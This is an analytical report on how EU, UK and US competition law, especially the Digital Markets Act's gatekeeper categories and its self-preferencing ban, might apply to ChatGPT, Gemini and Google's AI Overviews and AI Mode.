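|---|---|---|
| What the service does | Searches, in principle, all websites and returns results | Handles questions or tasks and, in response, gives access to other services or controls devices |
| Monthly end users | People who use the search engine, for example by making a query | People who use the assistant in any way |
| Yearly business users | Businesses with websites in the search index | Developers who offer an app or function through the assistant |
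| Closest part of ChatGPT | Web search | Connected apps and tasks |

The search category is the easier fit. The DMA's definition of a search engine, taken from a 2019 regulation on how platforms treat businesses, covers queries on any subject and results in any format. The Commission has already accepted that ChatGPT is a search engine under a similarly worded definition in the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That decision does not bind the Commission under the DMA, but it would be awkward for it to argue that the same function is a search engine under one law but not the other.

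OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). That is more than three and a half times the DMA's threshold of 45 million. The DSA and the DMA count users slightly differently, but the gap is so wide that ChatGPT's search function almost certainly meets the DMA's threshold.

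OpenAI also passes the financial test, whatever its European turnover, because a share sale in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion.

A search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites it indexes. A newspaper in Lyon or a hotel in Kraków would count, even if it has no account with OpenAI and has never appeared in an answer. But OpenAI draws partly on other companies' indexes, and the annex to the Digital Markets Act refers to the index "of the online search engine", so OpenAI could argue that sites it finds through Bing are Bing's business users. Even so, the threshold of 10,000 European businesses is very low for a service that searches the whole web.

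The three-year requirement keeps ChatGPT off the list for now. OpenAI launched the search function at the end of October 2024, so it cannot yet have three qualifying financial years. If 2025 is the first, 2027 will be the third. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028, the Commission could designate ChatGPT around May, and the duties would begin around November, four years after the search function launched.

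A qualitative investigation would avoid the wait but might not save much time. If the Commission opened one in January 2027 and met its usual twelve-month target, the duties would begin in mid-2028. The main advantage would be certainty, since the Commission would not have to establish that 2025 was a qualifying year.

OpenAI could respond that ChatGPT is not a gateway. The DMA protects businesses that use a platform to reach end users, but Agarwal and Sen found that people who read AI Overviews often do not visit the sites behind them. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, OpenAI could say that few businesses reach their customers through it. This argument has a perverse result, because a service would look less like a gatekeeper the more completely it replaced the websites it relied on. The annex supports the opposite view, since it counts indexed businesses whether or not anyone visits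 them. No court has decided the point for an answer engine.

Bing is a more useful precedent for OpenAI. A search service can have more than 45 million users and still matter little to businesses that get nearly all their search visitors from Google. ChatGPT seems to handle more queries than Bing, but OpenAI could similarly argue that businesses rely far more on Google for visitors.

As evidence of lock-in, the Commission could point out that an assistant that has stored a user's preferences and past conversations is harder to leave than a page of links. Switching costs are among the factors it considers in a qualitative investigation. But people can easily use two assistants side by side, and Google can show its own assistant to everyone who opens its search page.

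### ChatGPT as a virtual assistant

The search category covers only part of what ChatGPT does. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes the Digital Services Act designation as covering retrieval but not conversation. A DMA designation as a search engine would probably have the same boundary. If a user asks for the history of the Northern Ireland conflict and the model answers from its training data, it has not searched any websites. To answer questions about this week's news, the model needs recent pages. The search category would therefore cover most of what matters for news, but background questions about politics would often fall outside it.

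An AI answer engine might instead count as a virtual assistant. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions" and, in response, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. The Commission probably had products such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri in mind, but the wording does not limit the category to speech or to older technology.

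ChatGPT clearly processes questions, but whether it provides access to other services depends on what the user is doing. Since October 2025, developers have been able to offer apps inside ChatGPT, so a user can, for instance, look for a hotel on Booking.com without leaving the conversation. That use fits the definition well. Answering a question about a merger and listing three links below the answer fits it much less well, unless a link to a newspaper counts as access to the newspaper's service.

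Under this category, OpenAI would have to count everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who never use it to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million search users are only some of the total. ChatGPT would therefore meet the end-user threshold.

The requirement of at least 10,000 business users established in the EU would be harder to meet. For a virtual assistant, business users are developers who offered an app, or a function that makes an existing app accessible, through the assistant during the year. A newspaper would count if it built a ChatGPT app, but not if ChatGPT only cited articles on its website, even every day. The virtual assistant category could therefore cover an assistant that books travel and orders groceries, without counting the businesses most relevant to plurality.

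Both categories could apply to the same product, because the annex treats services in different categories as distinct even when a company offers them together as one product. The Commission could therefore designate ChatGPT's search function and its assistant function separately, at different times and on different evidence. The DMA's definition of ranking applies to both categories and covers cases where a service presents only one result.

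By April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. Amazon, Apple and Google had not done so for Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, although some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted all three on the list. Virtual assistants have been a category in the law for four years, but the Commission has little experience applying it that would help in a case about ChatGPT.

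### AI features inside a designated service

AI Overviews do not need to pass any of these tests because they are part of Google Search, which the European Commission designated in 2023. The DMA's definition of search results includes text, "a direct answer" and information displayed with the ordinary results. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on the *DMA Review* that an AI service is either an integral part of a designated service, and so already covered, or a distinct service that may need its own designation.

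The gatekeeper rules cover AI Overviews automatically, but in practice the Commission leaves it to Alphabet to make sure that the feature complies. In April, the Commission acknowledged the media industry's concerns about lost traffic and said it was monitoring the matter through its regular dialogue with the company.

AI Mode is a harder case because it has its own page. Google could argue that people use it for different purposes from ordinary search, which would make it a distinct service under the annex. The argument that it belongs to the same service seems stronger, because people reach AI Mode from Google Search, type questions into it and get answers based on Google's index.

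The Gemini app is in much the same position as ChatGPT, except that Google is already a gatekeeper, and some of its duties apply to data from its designated services even when it uses that data elsewhere. For example, Google may not use personal data from Google Search in a separately provided service such as Gemini unless the user agrees. OpenAI has no such duty under the DMA because it has no designated service.

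A reader who asks AI Overviews, Gemini and ChatGPT the same question will therefore get three similar answers, each under a different set of rules. Which rules apply depends on where the answer appears and who owns the page, not on how many people read it or how the model chose its sources.

### Why the 2026 review added no category

The DMA requires the Commission to review the law every three years, including the list of core platform services. For the first review, the Commission ran a separate consultation on AI from August 2025. Many respondents thought that the existing rules would deal with most problems if the Commission enforced them strictly. Many others wanted to change the law, either by adding a category for generative AI or by extending the definition of search engines to name AI services. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers and their affiliated organisations, urged caution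 because the sector was young and competitive.

The Commission's view was closest to the first position. It concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment, partly because gatekeepers had been subject to the duties for just over two years, which was too short to judge many of those duties. In January 2026 it had also opened two proceedings, both with consequences for AI services, to specify how Google must share search data and open Android to rivals. It wanted to learn from these before deciding whether the law had gaps. It intended to rely on competition law for conduct that the DMA does not cover.

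The review still left the question open. The Commission committed to assessing whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, and whether it needed a market investigation into a new category. It described AI as potentially "the most powerful general-purpose technology yet" and found that parts of the industry had strong economies of scale and network effects, the same features that led to the DMA.

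Some respondents asked the Commission to shorten the three-year period in the test for an entrenched position because AI services grow so quickly. The Commission refused because it considers the thresholds correct and prefers to handle exceptions through qualitative designation. That answer is reasonable only if the Commission is willing to open such cases, and it has not yet opened one for an AI assistant.

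The cloud decision is the only relevant designation since September 2026. It imposes no duties on ChatGPT or any other assistant, but it affects answer engines indirectly. Many AI companies rent the computers that run their models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so fairer terms could help smaller ones compete. More designations may follow. Commissioner Ribera has called AI and cloud services priorities and said that "more investigations are on the way", according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). Ribera did not name a company or a type of AI service.

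### Should the EU add a category for AI?

To add a service type, the Commission would have to carry out a market investigation, with a report due within 18 months, and then propose an amendment to the European Parliament and the member states. It can use a faster procedure to update the duties of existing gatekeepers, but not to change the list of services.

The original DMA took almost two years to go from proposal to law. At that pace, an investigation that opened in January 2027 would produce a new category around mid-2030, and the Commission would still have to designate gatekeepers in it. An amendment of a few lines might pass faster, though a proposal to regulate AI companies would attract heavy lobbying.

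The case for starting anyway is that the DMA binds companies that succeeded in earlier markets. Six of the seven gatekeepers were designated in 2023 for services such as search, social networks and app stores. If people now turn to assistants for what they used to look up on those services, the next gatekeeper may be a company with no designated service. Regulators using a test that looks back three years will identify that company only after its position is entrenched, which rules set in advance were supposed to prevent.

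A new category could also cover the whole product and include duties designed for AI answers. Under the existing categories, ChatGPT's duties might depend on whether the model searched the web for a particular answer, which OpenAI controls and users often do not notice. Publishers asked the Commission to extend the ban on self-preferencing explicitly to AI services. Other respondents wanted gatekeepers to license content on fair terms or let users take their chat history to a rival.

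One objection is that AI is a technology rather than a service. The categories on the list describe what a product does for its users, such as finding websites or running apps, and AI can be part of any of them. The Commission notes that the term may refer to an underlying model, a chatbot or a feature inside another service. Each has different business users. A model's customers are developers who build products with it, while a chatbot may depend on publishers, shops and app makers. A category wide enough for all of these would overlap with most of the list, and companies would argue about which rules applied. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by defining a narrower service, such as one that answers questions on any subject in composed text, but that definition might be out of date by the time it took effect.

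The other main objection is that early rules may deter new competitors. This is unconvincing for most start-ups, because the thresholds cover only companies with tens of millions of users and either billions in turnover or a market value of tens of billions. The Commission stresses that the DMA imposes no compliance costs on anyone else. The objection is stronger for OpenAI, because ChatGPT may be the most serious challenge Google Search has ever faced, and duties that slowed ChatGPT down could protect Google. A limited set of duties for emerging gatekeepers would reduce this risk without a change in the law.

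On balance, the existing categories look good enough to try first. A qualitative designation of ChatGPT as a search engine would take perhaps eighteen months and would cover the answers that depend on current reporting. The argument for a new category would be much stronger if the designation failed in court, or if people came to rely mainly on answers that involve no search. But waiting for either to happen would delay an amendment adding that category by several more years.

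None of these routes would make the number or range of an engine's sources a ground for designation, so an assistant would not become a gatekeeper because it cited only two newspapers.

### The British alternative

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the CMA to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The CMA defines the activity itself rather than choosing from a list of service types. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses rely on it. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it judges market power. The Act sets no user thresholds, so there is no presumption for the company to rebut.

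The CMA ended its first such investigation on 10 October 2025 by designating Google in general search. Google handled more than 90% of UK searches. The designation lasts five years and is not a finding that Google did anything wrong.

The flexible definition helped the CMA count AI Mode as part of general search in Britain, a question that remains unsettled in the EU. The result is otherwise similar. In both places, the special regime covers Google's AI answers when they appear within its search service, but not its separate assistant, Gemini, which the CMA has left out for now.

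Designation has less immediate effect in the UK than in the EU, where a full set of duties follows within six months. The CMA has to write and consult on each requirement separately. It introduced its rule on publishers' content in June 2026, about seventeen months after the investigation opened. That is close to the nineteen months of the EU's cloud cases, although the British rule deals specifically with AI answers and the EU's duties are general.

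For a standalone assistant, the British test is easier than the EU's because the CMA would not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a search engine or a virtual assistant, but harder because the CMA would have to prove substantial and entrenched market power. That is difficult while Google holds such a large share of searches and several companies offer competing assistants. The company's group must also have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Market value does not count, so the $500 billion valuation that satisfies the EU's financial test would not help the CMA.

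## Bans on favouring one's own services, from search results to AI answers

Of the duties that follow designation, Article 6(5) of the DMA comes closest to regulating what users see. It bans self-preferencing, which means ranking or displaying one's own service more favourably than similar services from others. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google for breaching this ban, but did not decide how it applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The ban grew out of a dispute over price comparison that began in 2009, and many of the same arguments will probably come up again in a case about AI answers.

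### Search neutrality and the first complaints

Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, was the first company to complain to the EU about how Google treated shopping rivals, according to The Star's *Google foes get chance to pick holes in RM11.3bil EU appeal* (2018). Its founders campaigned for search neutrality, the idea that a search engine should rank by relevance without favouring its owner's interests. Google's ranking system had demoted comparison sites in the ordinary results, while a box above those results promoted Google's own comparison service. Foundem objected that Google exempted its own service from the standards it applied to everyone else. The demotion could have an innocent explanation, since many comparison sites had little original material, and so could the box, since seeing prices there may help shoppers.

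The US Federal Trade Commission investigated similar complaints and closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013 without bringing a case. It accepted that some rivals had lost visitors, but thought Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements for users, who got direct answers faster. Rivals often lose business when a company improves its product, and American antitrust law does not protect them from that. Google promised to let websites keep their content out of some of its specialised services without leaving the ordinary results. Publishers later asked for a similar option for AI Overviews.

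The issue has since returned to the American courts through private lawsuits. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, sued Google in August 2024 for favouring its own local results. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, a magistrate judge has held that Yelp does not have to prove that Google is a monopoly.

### What the EU courts required in Google Shopping

The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion from the American agency. In June 2017 it decided that Google had abused its dominant position in search and fined it €2.4 billion, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's accounts. Google had displayed its own comparison service at or near the top of the page, with pictures and prices. The highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results, where few users look.

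In November 2021 the General Court upheld the whole fine but rejected a secondary finding that Google had harmed competition among general search engines. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

The Court of Justice held that a dominant company does not necessarily breach Article 102 by treating its own products better than its competitors' products. The Commission also had to show that the conduct departed from normal competition and could shut out rivals, which it did by examining how the market worked. Comparison sites got a large share of their visitors from Google's results and had no effective way to replace that traffic. Users concentrated on the first few results, so a site that Google moved down lost most of its visitors even though it remained in the index.

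Google argued that the Commission was in effect accusing it of refusing rivals access to its results page. In refusal cases, an enforcer normally has to prove that access is indispensable, which is very difficult. The court rejected Google's argument. Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v Idealo* explains that the court considered self-preferencing a separate abuse and required Google to treat rival comparison services the same way as its own.

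These conditions would make an Article 102 case easier against Google's AI answers than against a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT. Many websites still depend on visitors from Google, and the experiment by Agarwal and Sen showed that AI Overviews reduce those visits. ChatGPT has never sent most sites much traffic, so a site would struggle to prove that it depended on visitors from ChatGPT and lost them.

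The judgments also made it possible for competitors to win damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million, including interest, to the comparison site Idealo, which had asked for €3.3 billion, and about €107 million to the company behind another comparison site (Bloomberg Law, *Google Ordered to Pay €573 Million in German Shopping Suits*, 2025). Foundem had already closed by the time the Commission imposed the fine, and almost fifteen years passed between its complaint and the final judgment.

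### Whether any ranking can be neutral

Critics of search neutrality object that no neutral ranking exists. A search engine is useful because it ranks some pages above others, and no order is correct for everyone, because people who type the same words often want different things. Someone who searches for "jaguar", for example, may mean the animal or the car. On this view, a regulator who orders a search engine to be neutral replaces the company's judgment with the regulator's own.

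The objection is sound against a duty to rank results perfectly, but a ban on self-preferencing requires much less. Google may decide that shoppers want photographs and prices at the top of the page. The regulator must then check whether a rival comparison site with equally good photographs and prices can get the same display. It can do this without knowing the ideal order of results, just as a court can find that an employer paid two people differently for the same work without deciding what the work is worth.

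This reply depends on the results being comparable, so it works fairly well for two lists of flights but much less well for two explanations of a war. A company can also choose a criterion that sounds neutral but that its own service is best placed to meet, such as supplying data in a format the company designed. Enforcers therefore have to examine how a criterion works in practice. A further difficulty in American law is that rankings may be protected as speech.

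### The three-part test in the July 2026 decision

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the decision of 23 July, concerns Google's compliance since 7 March 2024, the day its DMA duties took effect. PPC Land, a trade news site on search advertising, describes the reasoning of the 153-page decision in detail. The Commission used a test with three parts:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from, or additional to, its search engine and appears in or beside the search results.
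2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

Most of the dispute concerned the first part. The Commission reasoned that a feature on the results page becomes a distinct service when it no longer serves a search engine's purpose of searching, in principle, all websites. For searches by people who may want to buy something, that happens when users can filter and compare competing offers on the page, for example by price, with a view to a transaction. For other searches, it happens when users can do something on the page unrelated to searching the internet, such as playing a game.

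A feature can also be distinct because of where its material comes from. Google builds its display of sports results mainly from data it licenses from a particular group of suppliers. The Commission concluded that such a display does not come from a search of all websites, regardless of how users interact with it.

On this basis the Commission identified nine services. Six help users find products, flights, trains, accommodation or local places, with Google Maps counted separately from the places service. The other three provide translations, sports results and games. The games include a version of solitaire that Google writes and shows to people who search for the game.

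Alphabet's main defence was that all of these are modern search results. It relied on the DMA's broad definition of results and pointed out that no search engine shows every type of website for every query. Alphabet also argued that a feature is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission should have to prove this with evidence about users. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but judged purpose by what a feature can do rather than by surveys of what people think they are using.

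The second part of the test is easier to meet than its counterpart in competition law. Alphabet wanted "similar" to mean that users regard the services as alternatives. The Commission instead compared the tasks the services perform and did not define a market. For sports results, it named Kicker, L'Équipe and Flashscore as similar services, although the first two are news publishers that do far more than list scores.

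The Commission assessed whether Google favours its own service by looking at how often the service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. In 2024 Google had given comparison sites larger entries and a tab of their own, but its product display still offered a preview page with prices, ratings, delivery costs and return policies, and a route to further offers. No individual rival had an equivalent. The Commission also objected to requiring rivals, without justification, to become Google's business partners before they can get equal prominence, an arrangement that makes them suppliers to the service they compete with.

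The Commission did not have to prove that any of this harmed competition. This is the largest difference from the Google Shopping judgment, where the effect on traffic to rivals' sites was central. It also helps to explain why the Commission moved faster this time, finding a breach 28 months after Google's duties began.

### The fine and Google's changes

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced a fine of €460 million for self-preferencing and another of €430 million for restrictions on app developers. The self-preferencing fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover, while the maximum was 10%. According to PPC Land, the Commission took into account how few decisions of this kind it had made when it set the amount.

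The order to stop may cost Google more than the fine. Google had 60 days to comply, a period that ended on 21 September by PPC Land's calculation. After that, the Commission can issue a further decision imposing daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Based on 2025 figures, the limit is about €49 million a day, and ten days at that rate would exceed the original fine.

Google can comply either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the prominence of its own. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, responded on the day of the decision that the company was having to "strip away" features such as instant prices for hotels and flights. The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner had disputed a similar claim in 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). He argued that the DMA does not require Google to remove direct links to hotels or push them down the page, and that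 Google had chosen to do so to set hotels against comparison sites.

Google changed its European results on 8 September. *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (Foo) reports that one specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants appears below them, without real-time prices. Google called this the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine and said tests with millions of users had shown much dissatisfaction. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google, so outsiders cannot check those figures.

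Others share Google's concern about hotels. In *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), a joint statement on the website of the European railway association CER, industry groups welcomed the finding but feared that Google's solution would favour intermediaries over companies that sell directly. PPC Land cites data from the hotel technology company Mirai showing that clicks fell by 30% and direct bookings by 36% for hotels in countries under the DMA, compared with other markets. These figures reflect Google's earlier changes. They show that treating a gatekeeper and its rivals equally can leave a third group worse off, but not whether another design would have avoided this.

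It is uncertain whether Google now complies fully. In July the Commission described Google's proposals for shopping, hotels and flights as substantial progress, and The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that Google was likely to avoid further fines. But according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Google Self-Preferencing*, a blog post by a marketing consultant, a campaign group called the Initiative for Neutral Search found on 26 September that a search for things to do in Brussels still produced Google's own row of travel advertisements at the top. One search can't establish how widespread the problem was.

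Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against that month's decision. An appeal would not by itself suspend the duty to comply. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports an appeal against a different decision, on sharing search data.

### Whether an AI answer is a distinct service

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. The European Commission says that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to these features and that the discussion will continue. Its announcement does not describe the proposals or give a timetable.

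In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court heard a case in which plastic surgeons objected to medical information in an AI Overview and argued, among other things, that the overview breached Article 6(5). PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court rejected this argument. The court treated the overview as a search result under the DMA because it appeared in response to a query and Google's system had generated it from websites in Google's index. The court also noted that the overview did not direct patients to another medical provider working with Google.

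The judgment does not bind the Commission and came ten months before the July decision, but its reasoning fits most overviews fairly well. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* quotes a more cautious reading from the lawyer Jens Ferner, that summaries are not automatically separate services as long as they relate to the query and do not displace outside offerings. Evidence that readers stop at the overview and visit fewer websites would make it harder to meet the condition on displacement.

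Complainants could also rely on the preamble to the DMA. The passage the European Commission quoted when it opened the Google case refers to results that "certain end users" consider or use as a service distinct from the search engine, and many people may well regard a conversation in AI Mode as different from a search. But the Commission has since preferred to look at what a feature can do, and a feature that finds and summarises pages still does much of what a search engine does.

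Whether AI Mode counts as a distinct service may therefore depend on the request. When a user asks it to translate a letter, it does the same job as Google's translation display, which the Commission has already classed as distinct. When a user asks for the date of a local election and gets it from an official website, the response looks like an ordinary search result. A single ruling on "AI Mode" would cover either too much or too little, so the Commission would do better to examine each function separately, as it did with the nine services.

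German courts disagree about a related question, whether an overview is Google's own statement. In a Munich case, an overview falsely linked two publishing companies to other firms. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that none of the pages beside the overview supported this claim. The court treated the overview as "a self-contained statement", according to Connor of the broadcaster DW, and Google said it would appeal. Developments Today's *A German court draws a narrower line around AI search liability* reports that a Berlin court, in a perfume trademark case, instead regarded an overview as a way of displaying search results.

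Neither ruling settles the DMA question, because Google could be responsible for the words of an overview even if the overview remains part of its search engine. The Munich reasoning is more useful to complainants on the facts, since a claim that appears in none of the sources is hard to describe as information that Google found by searching websites.

Licensing could change the result more than authorship does. If Google composed its answers mainly from articles supplied by a chosen group of publishers, the answers would resemble the sports display. The July decision leaves unclear how large the licensed share must be, and the share is hard to measure when a paragraph combines several sources. For example, one licensed article might supply the central claim while five pages from the open web supply background.

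Google would therefore face less risk under Article 6(5) if it composed answers from pages it crawls without paying for them than if it licensed journalism, which gives it an incentive not to license. A publisher that wants both payment and equal prominence could find that the two aims conflict.

Even if an AI answer counts as a distinct service, the ban applies only if someone else offers a similar service that Google also ranks. ChatGPT and Perplexity perform nearly the same task, but Google's results do not normally include their answers to the user's question, so Google could argue that it has nothing of theirs to rank. Publishers' explanatory articles do appear in the results, and the Commission's treatment of Kicker and L'Équipe suggests that a publisher can count as offering a similar service for one task. Newspapers may therefore have a better claim than rival AI companies when the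 answer is about public affairs.

### Two queries under the test

Suppose Google answers the earlier question of why critics object to the Paramount merger with three paragraphs composed from pages in its index and links to three outlets. On the Frankfurt court's reasoning, this answer is a search result, so the claim fails at the first part of the test.

If Google instead composed the same paragraphs mainly from articles that six newspapers supply under licence, the answer might be a distinct service. A seventh newspaper could argue that its own explanation of the merger performs a similar task but gets only a link further down the page. If the Commission agreed, Google would have to give such explanations comparable prominence or make its own answer less prominent, but it would not have to add any arguments against the merger.

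The sources cited in AI answers may offer an easier case, because YouTube, which Google owns, is plainly a distinct service, whether or not the written answer is one. Grossman and colleagues found that YouTube was a frequent first source in Google's AI products. That alone does not prove favouritism, because YouTube has an enormous number of videos and many may be the best source available. A fairer test would compare identical material. If CNN posts the same interview about the merger on YouTube and on its own website, an auditor could check which copy Google's answers cite, then repeat the comparison with hundreds of other clips. A consistent preference for YouTube would be good evidence of unequal treatment if differences in quality or access did not explain it.

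For the shopping query, suppose someone in Germany asks for a quiet washing machine under €500. The answer summarises reviews and then shows a grid of machines with photographs, prices and shops, which users can sort. The grid probably meets the first part of the test, because people can compare offers on the page in order to buy one. If Idealo, which offers a similar service, appears only as a text link, Google treats its own grid more favourably. Google would have to offer Idealo an equivalent display or remove the advantage of its grid. Putting the grid inside an AI answer should make no difference, since its functions stay the same.

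The paragraph above the grid is harder to judge. At first it may be an ordinary summary of reviews. But if the user replies, "Only show machines that can arrive by Friday", and the system narrows the choice, a test based on function should treat that sentence as a filter. The conversation itself then begins to look like a comparison service.

Giving rivals equal boxes would then not be enough. Suppose Idealo gets a grid the same size as Google's, but the AI-written paragraph includes only machines from Google's grid, with an instruction to choose from "the offers below". Most users would probably follow the text. To detect this, an enforcer would have to compare the products the model recommends over many runs with those each service offers. The remedy Google introduced in September covers positions on a page and has no obvious equivalent for the wording of an answer.

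### Favouring a viewpoint or somebody else's outlet

The ban covers services offered by the gatekeeper or by a business it controls. If Google bought a newspaper and its answers then cited that newspaper more prominently than similar ones, Article 6(5) could apply. But Google does not own the newspapers its answers cite most today, so relying heavily on a few of them does not favour a service of its own. A licensing agreement with a newspaper does not give Google control of it either.

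Article 6(5) could fill this gap only under a new interpretation, which no decision has yet adopted. Besides banning favouritism, it requires gatekeepers to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to ranking. A small newspaper could argue that Google breaches this duty if it ranks a large competitor higher without good reason. But the Commission's July order suggests a narrower reading, since it requires Google to treat other services fairly "by reference to its own services".

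The ban applies even less to political slant. Suppose an answer about a proposed wealth tax gives three arguments against it and none in favour, and cites only newspapers independent of Google. The answer does not favour a Google service over a competitor's, so the ban would not apply, whichever side the arguments supported. An enforcer could act under the ban only if the slant also promoted one of Google's own services, and even then the remedy would concern that service.

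The UK may take a broader approach to fairness between businesses. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a fair-ranking requirement for Google, separate from the publisher rule it imposed in June. Under the proposal, Google would have to show that it ranks results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and give businesses an effective way to raise complaints. A local newspaper that disappeared from Google's answers could have grounds to ask for an explanation even if Google offered no competing news service.

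Such a requirement would cover some conduct that Article 6(5) does not, but it would still protect businesses from unfair ranking rather than guarantee readers a range of opinion. If Google applied the same published criteria to every newspaper and the criteria happened to favour large national titles, a small newspaper might get a clear explanation and still not appear in the answers.

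## The US search monopoly case and its treatment of generative AI

A group of US states argued that Google had harmed competition by limiting the visibility of specialised travel, restaurant and shopping services in its search results, a complaint much like those behind the EU's ban on self-preferencing. In 2023 Judge Amit Mehta rejected that claim before trial because the states had not shown harm in the markets they had defined. The rest of the case, which concerned the contracts that make Google the default search engine on new phones and browsers, went ahead.

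The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar suit about two months later. On 5 August 2024, Judge Mehta held that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September 2025, summarises that ruling and decides what Google must do to repair the damage.

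### How default contracts kept rivals small

The court found that Google had monopoly power in the American markets for general search services and for the text advertisements that appear with search results. It did not find a monopoly in search advertising as a whole. Google's share of general search queries rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and on mobile devices it was nearly 95%. Users pay nothing to search, so the clearest evidence about price came from advertisers. Google had raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, largely without losing customers.

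Google broke the law through three kinds of contract. It paid browser developers, above all Apple and Mozilla, to make it the default search engine. It required Android phone makers that wanted its Play Store to install Google Search and Chrome too. It also shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile carriers, and gave the highest rates to those that preloaded no other search engine. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022.

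These contracts covered the defaults used for about half of all US queries. Another 20% reached Google through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, leaving less than a third of queries open to rivals.

According to the court, rivals lost scale, meaning a large volume of queries and records of how users respond to the results. A search engine uses both to improve. If most people who search for a phrase skip three results and settle on the fourth, that is good evidence that the fourth should come first. Queries also help show which pages are worth collecting and how often to revisit them. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results again, and the extra advertising revenue helps pay for the next round of default agreements. A small search engine's poor results drive away the users whose clicks would have improved them.

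People entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile. One of Google's ranking systems, Navboost, uses 13 months of clicks and queries, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

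Small search engines do worst on rare phrases of this kind, known as long-tail queries. These queries also matter to answer engines. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, estimated in court that a bit more than half of what its users want depends on them.

### Whether chatbots belong in the market

No witness at the 2023 trial described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines. In its 2024 ruling, the court accepted that AI might transform search but found that it had "not supplanted the traditional ingredients that define general search". The market shares in the ruling date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

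By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, chatbots were at the centre of the case. Witnesses from Google and OpenAI both said that the uses of search engines and chatbots partly overlap. People used either to answer questions, but they also asked chatbots to write code and make images. They rarely used chatbots to shop or to reach a particular website, and nearly 12% of Google queries are attempts to reach a particular website. The evidence on whether chatbots were replacing search was mixed. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. But Google's total US queries had grown by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews.

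Judge Mehta left chatbots outside the relevant market but considered whether the remedies could still cover them. He applied a test from the Microsoft litigation of the early 2000s, under which a remedy can cover a new technology that can work similarly to the products in the original case and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. He found that chatbots connected to a search index met both conditions because they retrieve information much as a search engine does.

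This approach avoided deciding whether chatbots and search engines belong in the same market, which could determine the outcome of the next case. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of American chatbot use in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. OpenAI would therefore have been the company most at risk of a monopoly finding in a market for chatbots alone, but Google's largest challenger in a market that included search engines.

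### Why AI "changed the course of this case"

Judge Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI had "changed the course of this case". The court widened the remedies to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. But Mehta also became more cautious about severe measures, because AI companies were already putting pressure on Google.

The government had asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, and Android too if other measures failed. The court refused, mainly because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, and because American law requires stronger proof of causation before a court breaks up a company. The government also offered no evidence that a sale of Android was feasible. MLex, a regulatory news service, described AI as the key reason Google kept Chrome, but the ruling gives more weight to these other reasons.

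AI had a clearer influence on the decision about payments. The government wanted to ban all payments by Google for defaults, and the judge agreed that a ban might open the market. But Apple would probably keep Google as its default anyway, since it considers Google the best search engine, and Google would save billions of dollars a year. Partners that did switch would probably earn less, because no rival could pay as much. Mozilla warned that losing this revenue might put its Firefox browser out of business.

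The court also cited an economic model of what would happen if Bing became the default in desktop browsers. In the model, Google's market share fell significantly, but many people who preferred Google ended up using Bing because they never changed the setting.

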